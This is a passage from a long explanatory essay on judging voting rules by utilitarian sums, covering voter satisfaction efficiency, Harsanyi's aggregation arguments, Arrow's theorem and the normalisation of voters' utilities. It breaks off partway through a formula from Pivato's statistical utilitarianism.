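# Utilitarianism as a tool for evaluating voting systems

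## How a sum of utilities scores a voting rule

A voting rule is a procedure that takes a ballot from every voter and returns a winner. Different rules can return different winners from the same electorate. One way to compare rules comes from utilitarianism, the ethical doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The theorist assigns a number to each voter's well-being under each candidate, adds up the numbers for each candidate, and rates a rule by how large its winners' totals tend to be. Many people who use this method are not utilitarians. They say that the sum is simple enough to compute and prove things with, and that the well-known objections to utilitarianism seldom matter when the task is only to compare voting rules.

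### The rules, and two ways to judge them

In an election for a single office, each voter has a utility for each candidate, a number for how good that candidate's victory would be for that voter. A candidate's utilitarian sum is the total of all voters' utilities for that candidate. Dividing by the number of voters gives the average, which puts the candidates in the same order as long as the electorate stays fixed. Utilities are cardinal information, meaning that they show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another, whereas an ordinal ranking shows only the order.

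Plurality collects the least information. Each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under instant-runoff voting, also known as ranked choice voting, voters rank the candidates. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next remaining choice, until one candidate has a majority. Positional scoring rules also use rankings, but give a fixed number of points for each place. The best known is the Borda count, whose points fall by equal steps. With four candidates, first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0.

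Other rules don't use rankings. In approval voting, voters approve as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. In score voting, they rate every candidate on a scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins. STAR voting (score then automatic runoff) uses the same kind of ballot, but the two candidates with the highest totals go to a runoff, and the one that more voters rated above the other wins.

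A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in one-to-one majority contests. An election may have no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Condorcet methods are rules that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

These rules can easily elect different candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election with 21 voters and four candidates. Plurality elects A, even though 13 of the 21 voters rank A last. The Condorcet winner is C, but the Borda count elects B, with 44 points to C's 38. Borda and Condorcet began the debate over such cases in the 18th century, and the encyclopedia describes it as still unsettled.

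Voting theorists have mostly tried to settle such disputes with criteria. Each criterion forbids some kind of bad result, and a rule either passes or fails it. Under one criterion, swapping ballots between voters must not change the outcome. Under another, a rule must not elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every one-to-one contest. No rule passes every criterion a reasonable person might want (Arrow's theorem is the famous proof), so someone has to weigh one failure against another. A list of passes and fails provides no weights, because it doesn't record how often a failure occurs or how much harm it does.

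A voting rule can also be judged by how good its winners are on average. In *A voting theory primer for rationalists*, Jameson Quinn (2018) called this the "statistical" approach and contrasted it with the "Arrovian" one, which he thought the field had focused on for too long. He wanted to know how often and how badly a rule goes wrong. He credited the approach to the mathematician Warren Smith, who in 2000 simulated elections under many rules and many assumptions about voters, though Quinn acknowledged that others had done similar work earlier. The Center for Election Science, a voting-reform group on whose board Quinn sat, draws the same contrast in its simulator's documentation, which says that a criterion shows whether a particular problem can ever happen, whereas an average shows how rarely problems of all kinds happen.

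### One election with 100 voters

An invented election makes the difference concrete. A hundred voters fall into three blocs, and everyone in a bloc has the same utilities.

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 25 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| **Utilitarian sum** | **475** | **735** | **450** |

B has by far the largest sum, because the two larger blocs both have B as a comfortable second choice and the smallest bloc likes B best.

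Suppose everyone votes honestly. Plurality elects A, with 40 votes to C's 35 and B's 25. Instant-runoff voting eliminates B first because B has the fewest first-choice votes. B's 25 ballots then pass to C, who beats A by 60 to 40. Yet B is the Condorcet winner, since B would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. Quinn's primer calls this pattern the center squeeze. A candidate in the middle loses first-choice support to rivals on both sides and is eliminated, even though that candidate would have beaten either rival one-on-one.

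The other rules elect B, though under approval voting this depends on how many candidates voters approve. The Borda count gives B 125 points, C 95 and A 80. If voters copy their utilities onto a score ballot, B wins with 735, and under STAR voting B beats A in the runoff. Under approval voting, all 100 voters approve B if they approve every candidate who is better than their own average. If they all approve only their favourite, approval voting is equivalent to plurality and A wins. The result changes from B to A only when more than four in five voters in each of the two larger blocs approve only their favourite.

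The winners can be compared on a scale where a candidate drawn at random scores 0% on average and the best candidate scores 100%. The average of the three sums is about 553, and the best candidate, B, is about 182 above it. A is about 78 below the average, so it scores −43%, and C is about 103 below, so it scores −57%. On this measure, drawing a candidate at random would have done better here, on average, than either of the two rules most widely used in English-speaking countries.

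In this election, the Condorcet loser criterion favors instant-runoff voting over plurality, while the sum of utilities favors plurality. A is the Condorcet loser, and plurality elected A, so plurality fails the criterion. Instant-runoff voting can never fail it, at least when voters rank everyone, because its winner has to beat the last remaining opponent head to head. But here it elected C, the candidate with the lowest sum of utilities. C's sum is only 25 points below A's, which is too small a gap to support a conclusion about the two rules, but the criterion doesn't show that such a gap is possible.

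### From one election to a score

A single election can flatter or shame any rule, so the method averages over many. Write W for the utilitarian sum of whoever wins, and E for the expected value over all the elections that might occur. Bayesian regret is the expected utility lost by electing the rule's winner instead of the best candidate:

BR(rule) = E[W(best)] − E[W(rule)]

Zero is perfect, and larger is worse. The unit is whatever unit the utilities happen to have, which makes figures from different simulations hard to compare. Voter satisfaction efficiency, or VSE, removes the unit:

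VSE(rule) = (E[W(rule)] − E[W(random)]) / (E[W(best)] − E[W(random)]) = 1 − BR(rule) / BR(random)

Here "random" means a candidate drawn by lot, regardless of the ballots. A rule that always picked the candidate with the highest total utility would score 100%, and the lottery scores 0%. Robert Weber introduced this measure in 1977 as a rule's "effectiveness", and Samuel Merrill called it "social utility efficiency" in the 1980s.

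VSE is a ratio of two expectations, which can differ greatly from the average of a rule's percentages in individual elections. In a hypothetical second election, everyone ranks the candidates exactly as before, but the two larger blocs rate B at 1 instead of 6 and 7. The sums are now 475 for A, 325 for B and 450 for C. Since the rankings have not changed, each ranked rule elects the same candidate as before. In this example, these two elections are the only ones that can happen, and they are equally likely.

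| Rule | First election | Second election | Average of the two percentages | VSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (elects A) | −43% | 100% | 28% | −8% |
| Instant-runoff (elects C) | −57% | 57% | 0% | −29% |
| Any Condorcet method (elects B) | 100% | −157% | −29% | 38% |

Averaging the percentages puts plurality first and Condorcet methods last, whereas VSE puts Condorcet methods first. The rankings differ because more is at stake in the first election, where the best candidate beats a random one by 182 points, than in the second, where the margin is 58. VSE weights each election by its stakes, as a utilitarian should, while an average of percentages counts elections equally however much welfare is at stake. The Center for Election Science gives −100% as the theoretical floor, but that is right only if the worst candidate is as far below average as the best is above it. In a single lopsided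 election the score can go lower, as the −157% here shows.

The two elections also show why the method needs cardinal information. Their rankings are identical, but the best candidate is B in one and A in the other. If both larger blocs give B the same utility, the sum favours B when that utility is above 3 and A when it is below 3. A ranked voting rule cannot respond to this difference because ranked ballots do not record it. The method also assumes that a point on one voter's scale is worth as much as a point on another's, which has long been disputed.

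Calculating the expectation requires a model of the elections as well as a voting rule. The Center for Election Science lists what this model needs. A voter model is a probability distribution from which the simulator draws the voters' utilities. A media model determines what voters know about one another, and a strategy model determines how they turn their feelings and knowledge into ballots. The strategy model can matter as much as the rule. In the first election above, 16 of C's 35 supporters could switch to B in order to stop A, and plurality would then elect B by 41 votes to 40. If 6 of B's supporters switched to C instead, for the same reason, C would win by 41 to 40. Plurality can therefore score −43%, 100% or −57% on the same set of utilities, depending on how people vote. A VSE figure depends on the voting rule, the way people vote and the assumed population of elections.

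According to the centre's documentation, the number does not account for a rule's complexity, its effects on who decides to stand and how candidates campaign, or any virtue unrelated to who wins. The documentation also distinguishes satisfaction, which is how a voter feels about the result on election night, from utility, which is what the voter gets from the winner's years in office. Simulations use satisfaction as a stand-in for utility, on the ground that there is no better choice than to trust the voter.

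### The defence of the sum as a model

Quinn, a statistician who died in 2025, according to the Equal Vote Coalition's *Jameson Quinn Memorial Fund*, made the most direct case for this approach. His 2020 LessWrong essay *Thoughts on Proportional voting methods* treats a single-winner rule as good insofar as it maximises expected utility. He wrote in a parenthesis that a reader may have reservations about utilitarianism as an ethical system and still find it "a useful model for the purposes of comparing voting methods in the abstract". He added that other ethical systems are not useful in this way.

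In the 2018 primer, Quinn described his own view as one of "ethical incompleteness", meaning that states of the world can be only partly ranked as better or worse, and he thought this was a good thing. A utilitarian sum, by contrast, ranks every state against every other. His defence covers only elections with a single winner. He thought the problem was much harder for legislatures, since it is unclear how the utility of a 60/40 split between two parties would compare with that of a 70/30 split, and he suspected that no mathematically clean measure could have all the desirable features.

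The essay's case for the sum is that a debate needs one agreed measure. Without it, people on every side give most weight to the scenarios in which their favourite rule does well, and nobody can settle whether a somewhat better rule is worth the extra complexity. This is a good argument for having a single measure, but it doesn't show that the measure should be the sum. The utility of the median voter, the utility of the worst-off voter, or the share of elections in which a rule finds the Condorcet winner could each serve the same purpose if people agreed on it.

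The Center for Election Science offers a different reason. According to its documentation, readers need not accept "full-blown Utilitarianism", only that, all else equal, more satisfaction is better than less and satisfying many is better than satisfying a few. Almost everyone agrees with that, but all else is rarely equal in an election. If B wins instead of A in the first election above, 40 voters lose 4 points each and 60 voters gain 7 points each. By the sum, B is the better winner, because the total gain of 420 exceeds the total loss of 160. The Center's premise is not enough to reach that conclusion, because it doesn't include a rule for weighing some voters' gains against others' losses. Adding up utilities is one such rule. Most people would accept its result in this case, but they would be accepting more than the Center's premise.

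An older forum comment, from around the end of 2014, contains a bolder defence. Its writer was very probably Quinn. The commenter spoke for the Center for Election Science under its other name, Electology, and described building and testing simulations of this kind. Quinn (2015), in *Hugos/Sad Puppies Guest Post by Jameson Quinn*, said he was on that organisation's board. A sceptic had asked for evidence that the simulations matched the real world. The commenter replied that they were not sure the utilitarian assumptions could be tested and did not regard them as true axioms, but argued that one needs them to get anywhere and that, in practice, reality is unlikely to violate them badly enough to spoil the results.

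The same comment contains a possible explanation. If voters are poor judges of what is good for them, so that their preferences track their real utilities badly, that would be bad for democracy, the commenter argued, but plurality would still be worse than approval voting. More generally, an error that affects every rule equally does not change how the rules compare. On this view, the standard objections to utilitarianism could all be sound without undermining the comparison, as long as the cases they rely on occur about as often, and do about as much harm, under each rule.

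The argument is decent, but it depends on a condition that can fail. Suppose one bloc of voters feels everything twice as intensely as the rest, or only reports that it does. Score ballots, unlike ranked ballots, can carry that intensity into the count. Utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether the intensity deserves that weight, and their disagreement matters more for rules that use score ballots than for rules that use ranked ones.

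### Three versions of the claim

The claim that utilitarianism is a useful model for comparing voting rules can mean at least three things, and people often mistake a defence of one for a defence of another.

On the truth version, utilitarianism is correct, so the best candidate is the one with the largest sum of utilities, and VSE measures what matters in an outcome. Quinn did not make this claim or need it.

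On the one-good version, total utility is one good among several, which may include fair shares, respect for majorities and the protection of minorities. The centre's "all else equal" argument supports this version, which is hard to deny but weak, because a higher VSE counts in a rule's favour but a rule with a lower VSE might still be better.

On the proxy version, the sum ranks voting rules in the same or nearly the same order as a better theory of value would, whatever that theory turns out to be. Anyone who uses VSE to say, without qualification, that one rule is better than another needs something close to this to be true. It can be true even if utilitarianism is false, just as an inaccurate thermometer can still rank ten rooms correctly by warmth.

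The 100-voter election shows how the proxy version can succeed and fail. In the original election, B has the largest sum, the highest median utility (7, against 4 for C and 3 for A) and the best-placed worst-off voter (6, against 0 for both rivals), and is also the Condorcet winner. A theorist who cared about any one of these things would reach the utilitarian's answer. But the criteria disagree about A and C. The sum favours A, and therefore plurality, which elects A. The median utility and a majority of 60 to 40 favour C, and therefore instant-runoff voting, which elects C. In the second election, the criteria also disagree about the best candidate. The sum now favours A, while B is still the Condorcet winner and still the best choice for the worst-off voter, though only by a single point on that last measure. The proxy version depends on how common each kind of election is, and on whether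 the disagreements consistently count against particular rules or cancel out.

Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different versions. Arguments that derive the sum from axioms about rational and impartial choice bear on the truth version, and if they succeed, the other two versions follow. Theorems about which rule yields the highest expected sum, or how far a rule can fall short of the best sum in the worst case, take the sum as given, so they cannot test the truth version or the one-good version. They bear on the proxy version when someone proves a matching result for another measure of welfare, or shows that none holds. Simulations test the proxy version more directly, because a researcher can score the same simulated elections by the sum and by another measure and see whether the ranking of the rules changes.

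Thought experiments, by contrast, matter most for the truth version. A utility monster, an imaginary being who gains so much from everything that maximizing the sum means giving it everything, is a serious problem for that version. The one-good version survives because other goods can outweigh the sum. The proxy version is affected only if something like the monster appears in real electorates and some voting rules favor it more than others do. Studies of ordinary moral judgement can show whether people treat the total as a good at all, and which rival measures they would put beside it. They cannot show that utilitarianism is true, unless popular opinion determines moral truth. Ratings from real voters have a narrower use, though perhaps the most important one for the proxy version. Researchers can use them to estimate how often the candidate with the largest sum is also the choice of the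 majority, the median voter and the worst-off, and which rules fail to elect that candidate when the measures agree.

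## Arguments for adding utilities, and the problem of comparing voters

The truth version of the claim needs an argument that the total is the right thing to maximise, and for a long time utilitarians did not have one. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up everyone's gains and subtract everyone's losses, but he never explained why they should simply add rather than, for example, give extra weight to people who are badly off. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), Mill, Sidgwick and Hare also took adding for granted. The economist John Harsanyi supplied two arguments for it, in 1953 and 1955, and both rest on a particular way of measuring utility.

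### Measuring utility with lotteries

Suppose a voter likes candidate A best and C least, and their utilities are fixed at 10 and 0. To find B's utility, a researcher can offer the voter a choice between B for certain and a lottery that elects A with some probability and C otherwise. If the voter is indifferent when A's chance is 60%, B's utility is 6. Theorists call such numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

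The method works for anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries, and does so transitively. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it, and no outcome is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Such a person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so 100, 80 and 50 would describe this voter as well as 10, 6 and 0. The numbers show that the step from B up to A is two-thirds as large as the step from C up to B, but not how either step compares with one on another voter's scale.

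### The impartial observer

In 1953, Harsanyi considered what someone would choose for a society without knowing which of its members they would be. Suppose an observer has an equal chance of being any of the 100 voters in the first election above. Under B, the observer has a 40% chance of a utility of 6, a 35% chance of 7 and a 25% chance of 10, which gives an expected utility of 7.35. The expected utilities under A and C are 4.75 and 4.50. These equal the electorate's average utilities because the observer is equally likely to be each voter. If moral judgements are the preferences a rational person would have in this position, the morally better of any two candidates is the one with the higher sum of utilities.

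The arithmetic is trivial, so any controversy must be about the set-up. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, separated two steps that Harsanyi treated as one. The first goes from being impartial to not knowing who you are, and the second from not knowing to assigning equal probabilities. The second step is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which has well-known problems. The philosopher John Rawls accepted a version of this ignorance but refused to assign probabilities. His choosers look at the worst position they might end up in. In the second election above, where the two larger blocs rate B at only 1, Harsanyi's observer picks A, by 4.75 to 3.25. A Rawlsian chooser picks B, because the worst-off voter gets 1 under B and 0 under either rival.

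Another question is whose tastes the observer uses. The economist William Vickrey had published a similar argument in 1945, in which observers know their own tastes and are ignorant only of their income. Mongin shows that this gives a utilitarian formula only if everyone has the same attitude to risk, which they do not. Harsanyi's observer takes on the tastes of whichever person they turn out to be. That is a better model of impartiality, but the observer now has to judge whether being a supporter of A when A wins is better or worse than being a supporter of C when C wins. Observers might make this interpersonal comparison differently. Harsanyi needs them all to agree, and Mongin argues that he never justified this. Without that agreement, each observer has their own utilitarian formula. Mongin concludes that the argument cannot fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality, even if we are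 generous about its technical assumptions.

### The aggregation theorem

The second argument does without the observer. In Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the premises concern how lotteries rank, both for each person and overall. In a common modern statement they are:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility.
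2. The overall ranking of lotteries, by how good they are all things considered, obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.)

The overall ranking therefore orders lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

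Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example about fruit to show how a sum comes out of premises that never mention addition. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann could also get an apple and Bob a strawberry. W stands for the overall value of an outcome, with Ann's fruit listed first, and is set at 0 when both get coconuts. The example compares two coin tosses. On the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. On the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry.

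Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut either way. Each toss is therefore as good as the other for both of them, and by premise 3 the two are equally good overall. By premise 2, the value of a lottery is its expected value, so

½ W(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½ W(apple, coconut) + ½ W(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of the two benefits together is the sum of their separate values. We can then connect each value to one person's own utility. If Ann's utility for an apple is 0.7, on a scale where a banana is 1 and a coconut is 0, then she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut. Bob gets a coconut either way, so W(apple, coconut) must be 0.7 times W(banana, coconut), which is Ann's weight. The same reasoning works for Bob,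 so the overall value is Ann's weight times her utility plus Bob's weight times his.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. An egalitarian will reject premise 3, because it counts the two coin tosses as equally good even though the first always leaves Ann and Bob with similar fortunes and the second never does. A later section discusses objections about distribution.

Elections raise a different difficulty with premise 3, because the theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and voters often disagree about what a candidate will do. Suppose one voter prefers A to B because she is sure A will raise tariffs, and another prefers A because he is sure A will cut them. At least one of them is wrong, so it isn't clear that their agreement on A counts for much. Greaves reports in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Mongin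 and the economist Claude d'Aspremont object to the principle on these grounds. They argue that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference.

### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that even if we accept all three premises, Harsanyi hasn't proved utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but the numbers added in his theorem describe rankings of lotteries and might not measure welfare.

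Suppose that for two people, the lottery-based utility of an outcome is the square root of their welfare in it. One policy gives them welfare of 9 and 0, and another gives them 4 each. Total welfare is higher under the first policy, by 9 to 8, but total lottery-based utility is higher under the second, by 4 to 3. A classical utilitarian would therefore choose the first policy, while Harsanyi's formula with equal weights selects the second. Here the formula matches prioritarianism, the rival view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. So the theorem doesn't settle the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians unless we also assume that lottery-based utility measures welfare.

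Harsanyi thought the complaint was empty. In his view, if Sen agreed that we should maximise a weighted sum of these numbers, Sen was a utilitarian using different vocabulary to hide it, which Harsanyi called a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves concedes that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but thinks he was right to miss it. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one definite quantity, because several scales fitted what people meant. There were facts about which of two lives was better for someone, but possibly none about whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi chose one scale and showed that utilitarianism is true on it. If so, the square-root example describes a choice between two scales, and there is no further fact about which one is really welfare. Greaves calls this conclusion tentative.

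Greaves's defence does not cover the weights. A von Neumann–Morgenstern scale has an arbitrary unit, so we can always stretch each person's scale until the weights disappear from the formula. But this doesn't show that a unit on Ann's stretched scale is worth the same to her as a unit on Bob's is to him. She accepts this criticism and sets it aside. The theorem leads to weighted utilitarianism, on which some people may count for more than others. Later authors have derived equal weights by adding an anonymity axiom, which requires that swapping people's positions makes no difference. The axiom is hard to object to, but it depends on scales that are already comparable, and the theorem doesn't provide them.

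Voting theorists have a further problem, since their numbers rarely come from choices between lotteries. A survey respondent who rates a candidate 6 out of 10 may not think that candidate is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best candidate and a 40% chance of the worst. If not, neither of Harsanyi's arguments is a reason to add up the ratings. Models of strategic voting fit his theory better, because strategic voters weigh the chances of different outcomes. The behaviour these models predict makes sense only if their utilities represent preferences between lotteries.

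### Why economists stopped comparing people

Harsanyi was arguing against the prevailing view of his time. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins had argued that almost every policy helps some people and harms others, so recommending one requires a value judgement that the gains outweigh the losses. He said economists cannot claim scientific authority for that judgement, though he did not deny that we all make such comparisons in daily life. In a later version of the argument, the economist Roger Myerson said that people's choices give us no evidence for these comparisons. We can learn how much someone likes apples by watching what they choose, but nobody ever chooses between being Ann with an apple and being Bob with a strawberry.

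Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951, in a passage that Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, quotes at length. Arrow wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Utility, he thought, means only what we can read off behaviour, and any rescaling that keeps a person's options in the same order explains ordinary choices just as well. That left theorists with rankings, and Arrow proved how little can be done with them. If there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking while meeting three further conditions:

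- If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B. (This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
- No single voter's strict preferences always decide the matter.

Majority rule applied to each pair of candidates meets all three conditions, but it can produce cycles like the one in the previous section, so its results are not always transitive. The Borda count always gives a transitive ranking but violates independence. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC and two rank them BCA. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the two voters move C to the bottom, so that they rank the candidates BAC, A wins with 8 points to B's 7, even though no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

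Letting voters report cardinal utilities does not avoid Arrow's theorem unless the utilities are also comparable between people, as Sen proved in 1970. By independence, society's ranking of A and B can use only each voter's utilities for A and B. If scales are not comparable, we can stretch and shift each voter's scale separately without affecting society's ranking. Utilities of 10 for A and 9 for B can then be rescaled to 1 and 0, and so can utilities of 10 and 2. Only each voter's order of A and B remains, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

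If units of utility are comparable between voters, we can rank candidates by total utility. This utilitarian ranking is transitive, respects unanimity and has no dictator. It also satisfies independence, since C's utilities don't affect the totals for A and B. In 1977 d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that adding utilities is more or less the only method that satisfies independence and an unrestricted domain along with two added conditions, anonymity and a strong form of unanimity. They also required the ranking to stay the same when we shift each voter's zero separately or stretch everyone's scale by the same factor.

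The proof is short for two voters. Suppose A gives the first voter 3 points more than B does and the second voter 3 points fewer, so that we can write A as (3, −3) and B as (0, 0). By anonymity, (−3, 3) must compare with (0, 0) in the same way as A does. Shifting each voter's zero doesn't change the comparison, so we can add 3 to each of the first voter's numbers and subtract 3 from each of the second's. Then (−3, 3) becomes (0, 0), which is B, and (0, 0) becomes (3, −3), which is A. So if A is at least as good as B, then B is at least as good as A, and vice versa, which means they tie. The same argument applies whenever one voter's gain equals the other's loss. If the gain is larger than the loss, subtracting half the difference from each voter's number for A gives an option that ties with B. Both voters prefer A to this option, so A beats B.

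Much of this result's strength comes from the assumption that we can shift each voter's zero freely. Under that assumption, we can't tell who is worse off, so we can't use a method that favours the worst-off voter. Someone who cares about the worst-off will say that the assumption discards the information that matters most. The theorem shows that we should add utilities if we can compare gains and losses between voters but not their levels of welfare.

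### Ballots and the utilities behind them

Hillinger thought the comparison between voters should take place on the ballot. He proposed that voters score every candidate on a common scale, free to give any score to any candidate, and that the highest total wins. Approval voting and score voting both qualify, though he preferred a scale of −1, 0 and 1. He pointed out that people score this way everywhere except in political elections. Teachers, for example, grade on a fixed scale, and nobody asks them to give 30 points to the best pupil in a class of 30, 29 to the next and so on down to 1. He also applied Harsanyi's observer argument to a constitutional convention. If selfish delegates think that any ballot in a future election is equally likely to express their own preferences, then the winner's average score is their expected utility, and they will all vote for utilitarian voting.

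Arrow had already considered and rejected a rule of this sort. In his example, two voters give A 1, B 0.9 and C 0, and a third gives B 1, A 0.5 and C 0. B wins by 2.8 to 2.5. If C, everyone's last choice, is removed and each voter uses the full scale again, the first two voters give A 1 and B 0, the third does the opposite, and A wins by 2 to 1. Hillinger answered that scores on an independent scale would not change when C leaves, just as a stick doesn't change length when the stick beside it is taken away. But he admitted that with only two candidates, voters have a strong incentive to use the whole scale. The rule therefore satisfies independence only if voters don't rescale their scores when the set of candidates changes.

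Lehtinen (2015) gives a better diagnosis in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*. He thinks Arrow fails to separate what voters want from what they write on their ballots. If the numbers describe how strongly the three voters feel, they don't change when C drops out. B is still better than A by 2.8 to 2.5, but the ballots no longer record it. The interpersonal comparison belongs to the set of utilities, which Lehtinen calls the utility profile, and not to any voting rule. Some theorists are therefore mistaken when they say that score voting compares people's utilities while ranked rules avoid the problem.

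From this he argues that evaluating voting rules requires such comparisons. Without them, voters' preferences alone don't determine which candidate is best, so one can only judge rules by the criteria they satisfy. But theorists check these criteria assuming that everyone votes honestly. When people vote strategically, every rule can violate every criterion that was supposed to distinguish it from other rules. Lehtinen concludes that the criteria can't rank real voting rules. He proposes instead to define the best candidate as the one with the largest sum of utilities, and then study how often each rule elects that candidate.

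The negative half of Lehtinen's argument proves less than he wants. Even if two rules can both violate a criterion, one may do so once in a thousand elections and the other once in ten. A theorist could count these violations without comparing voters' utilities, but would need such comparisons to weigh the harm the violations do. In the positive half, Lehtinen takes it as obvious that the strength of preferences matters and says that the only options are then the sum or the product of utilities, but he doesn't argue for the sum.

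He agrees that we have no reliable way to compare the utilities of real voters. His most useful claim is that a theorist who tests every rule on the same profile makes the same comparison each time, and so does not favour any rule. He thinks this even-handedness is enough. If he is right, a voting theorist can ignore most of what Robbins and Arrow said.

### Three ways to add the same hundred voters

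A theorist who adds voters' utilities must still choose a scale. Normalisation, which rescales each voter's utilities before adding them, can change the winner. Suppose 51 voters have a utility of 10 for A and 9 for B, and 49 voters have 0 for A and 10 for B. B wins if the raw utilities are added, but A wins if each voter's utilities are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Scale | A | B | Winner |
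|---|---|---|---|
| Raw utilities | 510 | 949 | B |
| Each voter runs from 0 to 1 | 51 | 49 | A |
| Each voter's utilities add up to 1 | 26.8 | 73.2 | B |

On the raw utilities, B is far better, because the majority would barely notice the difference and the minority would lose everything if B were defeated. Rescaling each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1 turns both a slight preference and a desperate one into a 1 and a 0. With two candidates, this version of utilitarianism is therefore the same as majority rule, whatever the original utilities were. A VSE study that used it would give majority rule a perfect score in every two-candidate election, so we would learn nothing about majority rule from the score.

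Adding a third candidate can reverse the rescaled result. Suppose all 100 voters have a utility of 0 for C. The majority's rescaled utilities are then 1 for A and 0.9 for B, the minority's are 0 for A and 1 for B, and B wins by 94.9 to 51. Without C, A won narrowly, even though the raw sums for A and B are the same in both cases.

The third scale gives every voter the same total utility, and much of the work on distortion, the worst-case measure covered in a later section, uses it. It gives the intuitively right answer here, but only because the utilities start from a natural zero. If we measure each voter's utilities from their least-liked candidate, the 51 voters have 1 for A and 0 for B, the 49 have the opposite, and A wins again by 51 to 49. Lottery-based utilities have no natural zero, so the choice between these two answers is arbitrary. This scale also gives less weight to voters who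 like several candidates. Someone with utilities of 10, 10 and 0 for three candidates ends up with 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while someone with 10, 0 and 0 ends up with 1, 0 and 0. Both lose 10 if their worst candidate beats their best, but the first voter's loss counts half as much.

Justifying raw sums over the other scales would require a unit of welfare that means the same thing for everyone. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, recommends the economist Francis Edgeworth's unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. This proposal is concrete, but it would give extra weight to people who notice finer differences, and no election collects such data. Quadratic voting, in which each additional vote on an issue costs more than the last, is meant to measure how strongly people feel by what they will give up.

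The best-known case for the 0-to-1 scale is *Relative Utilitarianism*, a 1999 paper by the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens. They started from voters' preferences over lotteries, which have no common unit, and weakened Arrow's conditions until some method could satisfy them. The only method that does is to rescale each voter's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to run from 0 to 1 and add them. The important change is to independence, which now requires only that removing a redundant candidate leave the ranking of the others unchanged. A candidate is redundant if everyone considers that candidate exactly as good as the same lottery over the others. The unwanted C above is not redundant, because the majority considers C worse than any lottery between A and B, so the axioms allow C to change the result.

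The axioms help justify the 0-to-1 scale, but they don't show that it measures welfare. If we know only voters' preferences over lotteries, and two voters have exactly opposite preferences, anonymity gives us no reason to side with either. That principle is meant for cases where we don't know how much each voter stands to gain or lose. In the 51–49 election we have stipulated those stakes, and the axioms require us to ignore them.

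The 0-to-1 scale is surely false as a claim about psychology. Lehtinen quotes the philosopher James Griffin's remark that "it is not the case that we all reach the same peaks and valleys", and defends roughly equal scales on moral grounds. If each person should have one vote, and the reason for this has to do with welfare, then nobody's utility should weigh much more than anyone else's. He suggests a ratio of at most two to one. This is reasonable as a principle of political equality, but a theorist who adopts it is asking which candidate does best when everyone is stipulated to count about equally, rather than which candidate does the most good. The standard then includes quite a lot of what critics find attractive in majority rule before any voting rule is tested.

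The same choice still arises in recent work. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Voting* (2026) also deals with interpersonal comparison by equalising every voter's input, and offers a proof that the resulting system satisfies Arrow's conditions. Whether any such system avoids the problem with C depends on whether the equalising step changes when a candidate enters or leaves.

### When errors average out

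The most encouraging reply to the problem of comparing voters is that even if we can't compare any two voters accurately, the errors might cancel in a large electorate. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato 2013) works out when they do. Each voter i has a utility function uᵢ and a calibration constant cᵢ, which would convert that voter's scale into a common unit. The true social welfare of a candidate is the average of cᵢuᵢ. The theorist doesn't know the constants and observes each uᵢ only with random error, so the theorist adds up the observed utilities as if every constant were 1.

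Pivato assumes that the constants are independent of one another, with an average of 1 and limited variance, and that the errors are independent with an average of zero. The gap between the observed and the true welfare of a candidate is then an average of many independent mistakes, and its variance shrinks in proportion to the number of voters. He proves that the candidate with the highest observed total is within δ of the best possible welfare, with probability at least 1 − p, once the number of voters reaches

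8(M²σ²_c + σ²_ε) / (pδ²)

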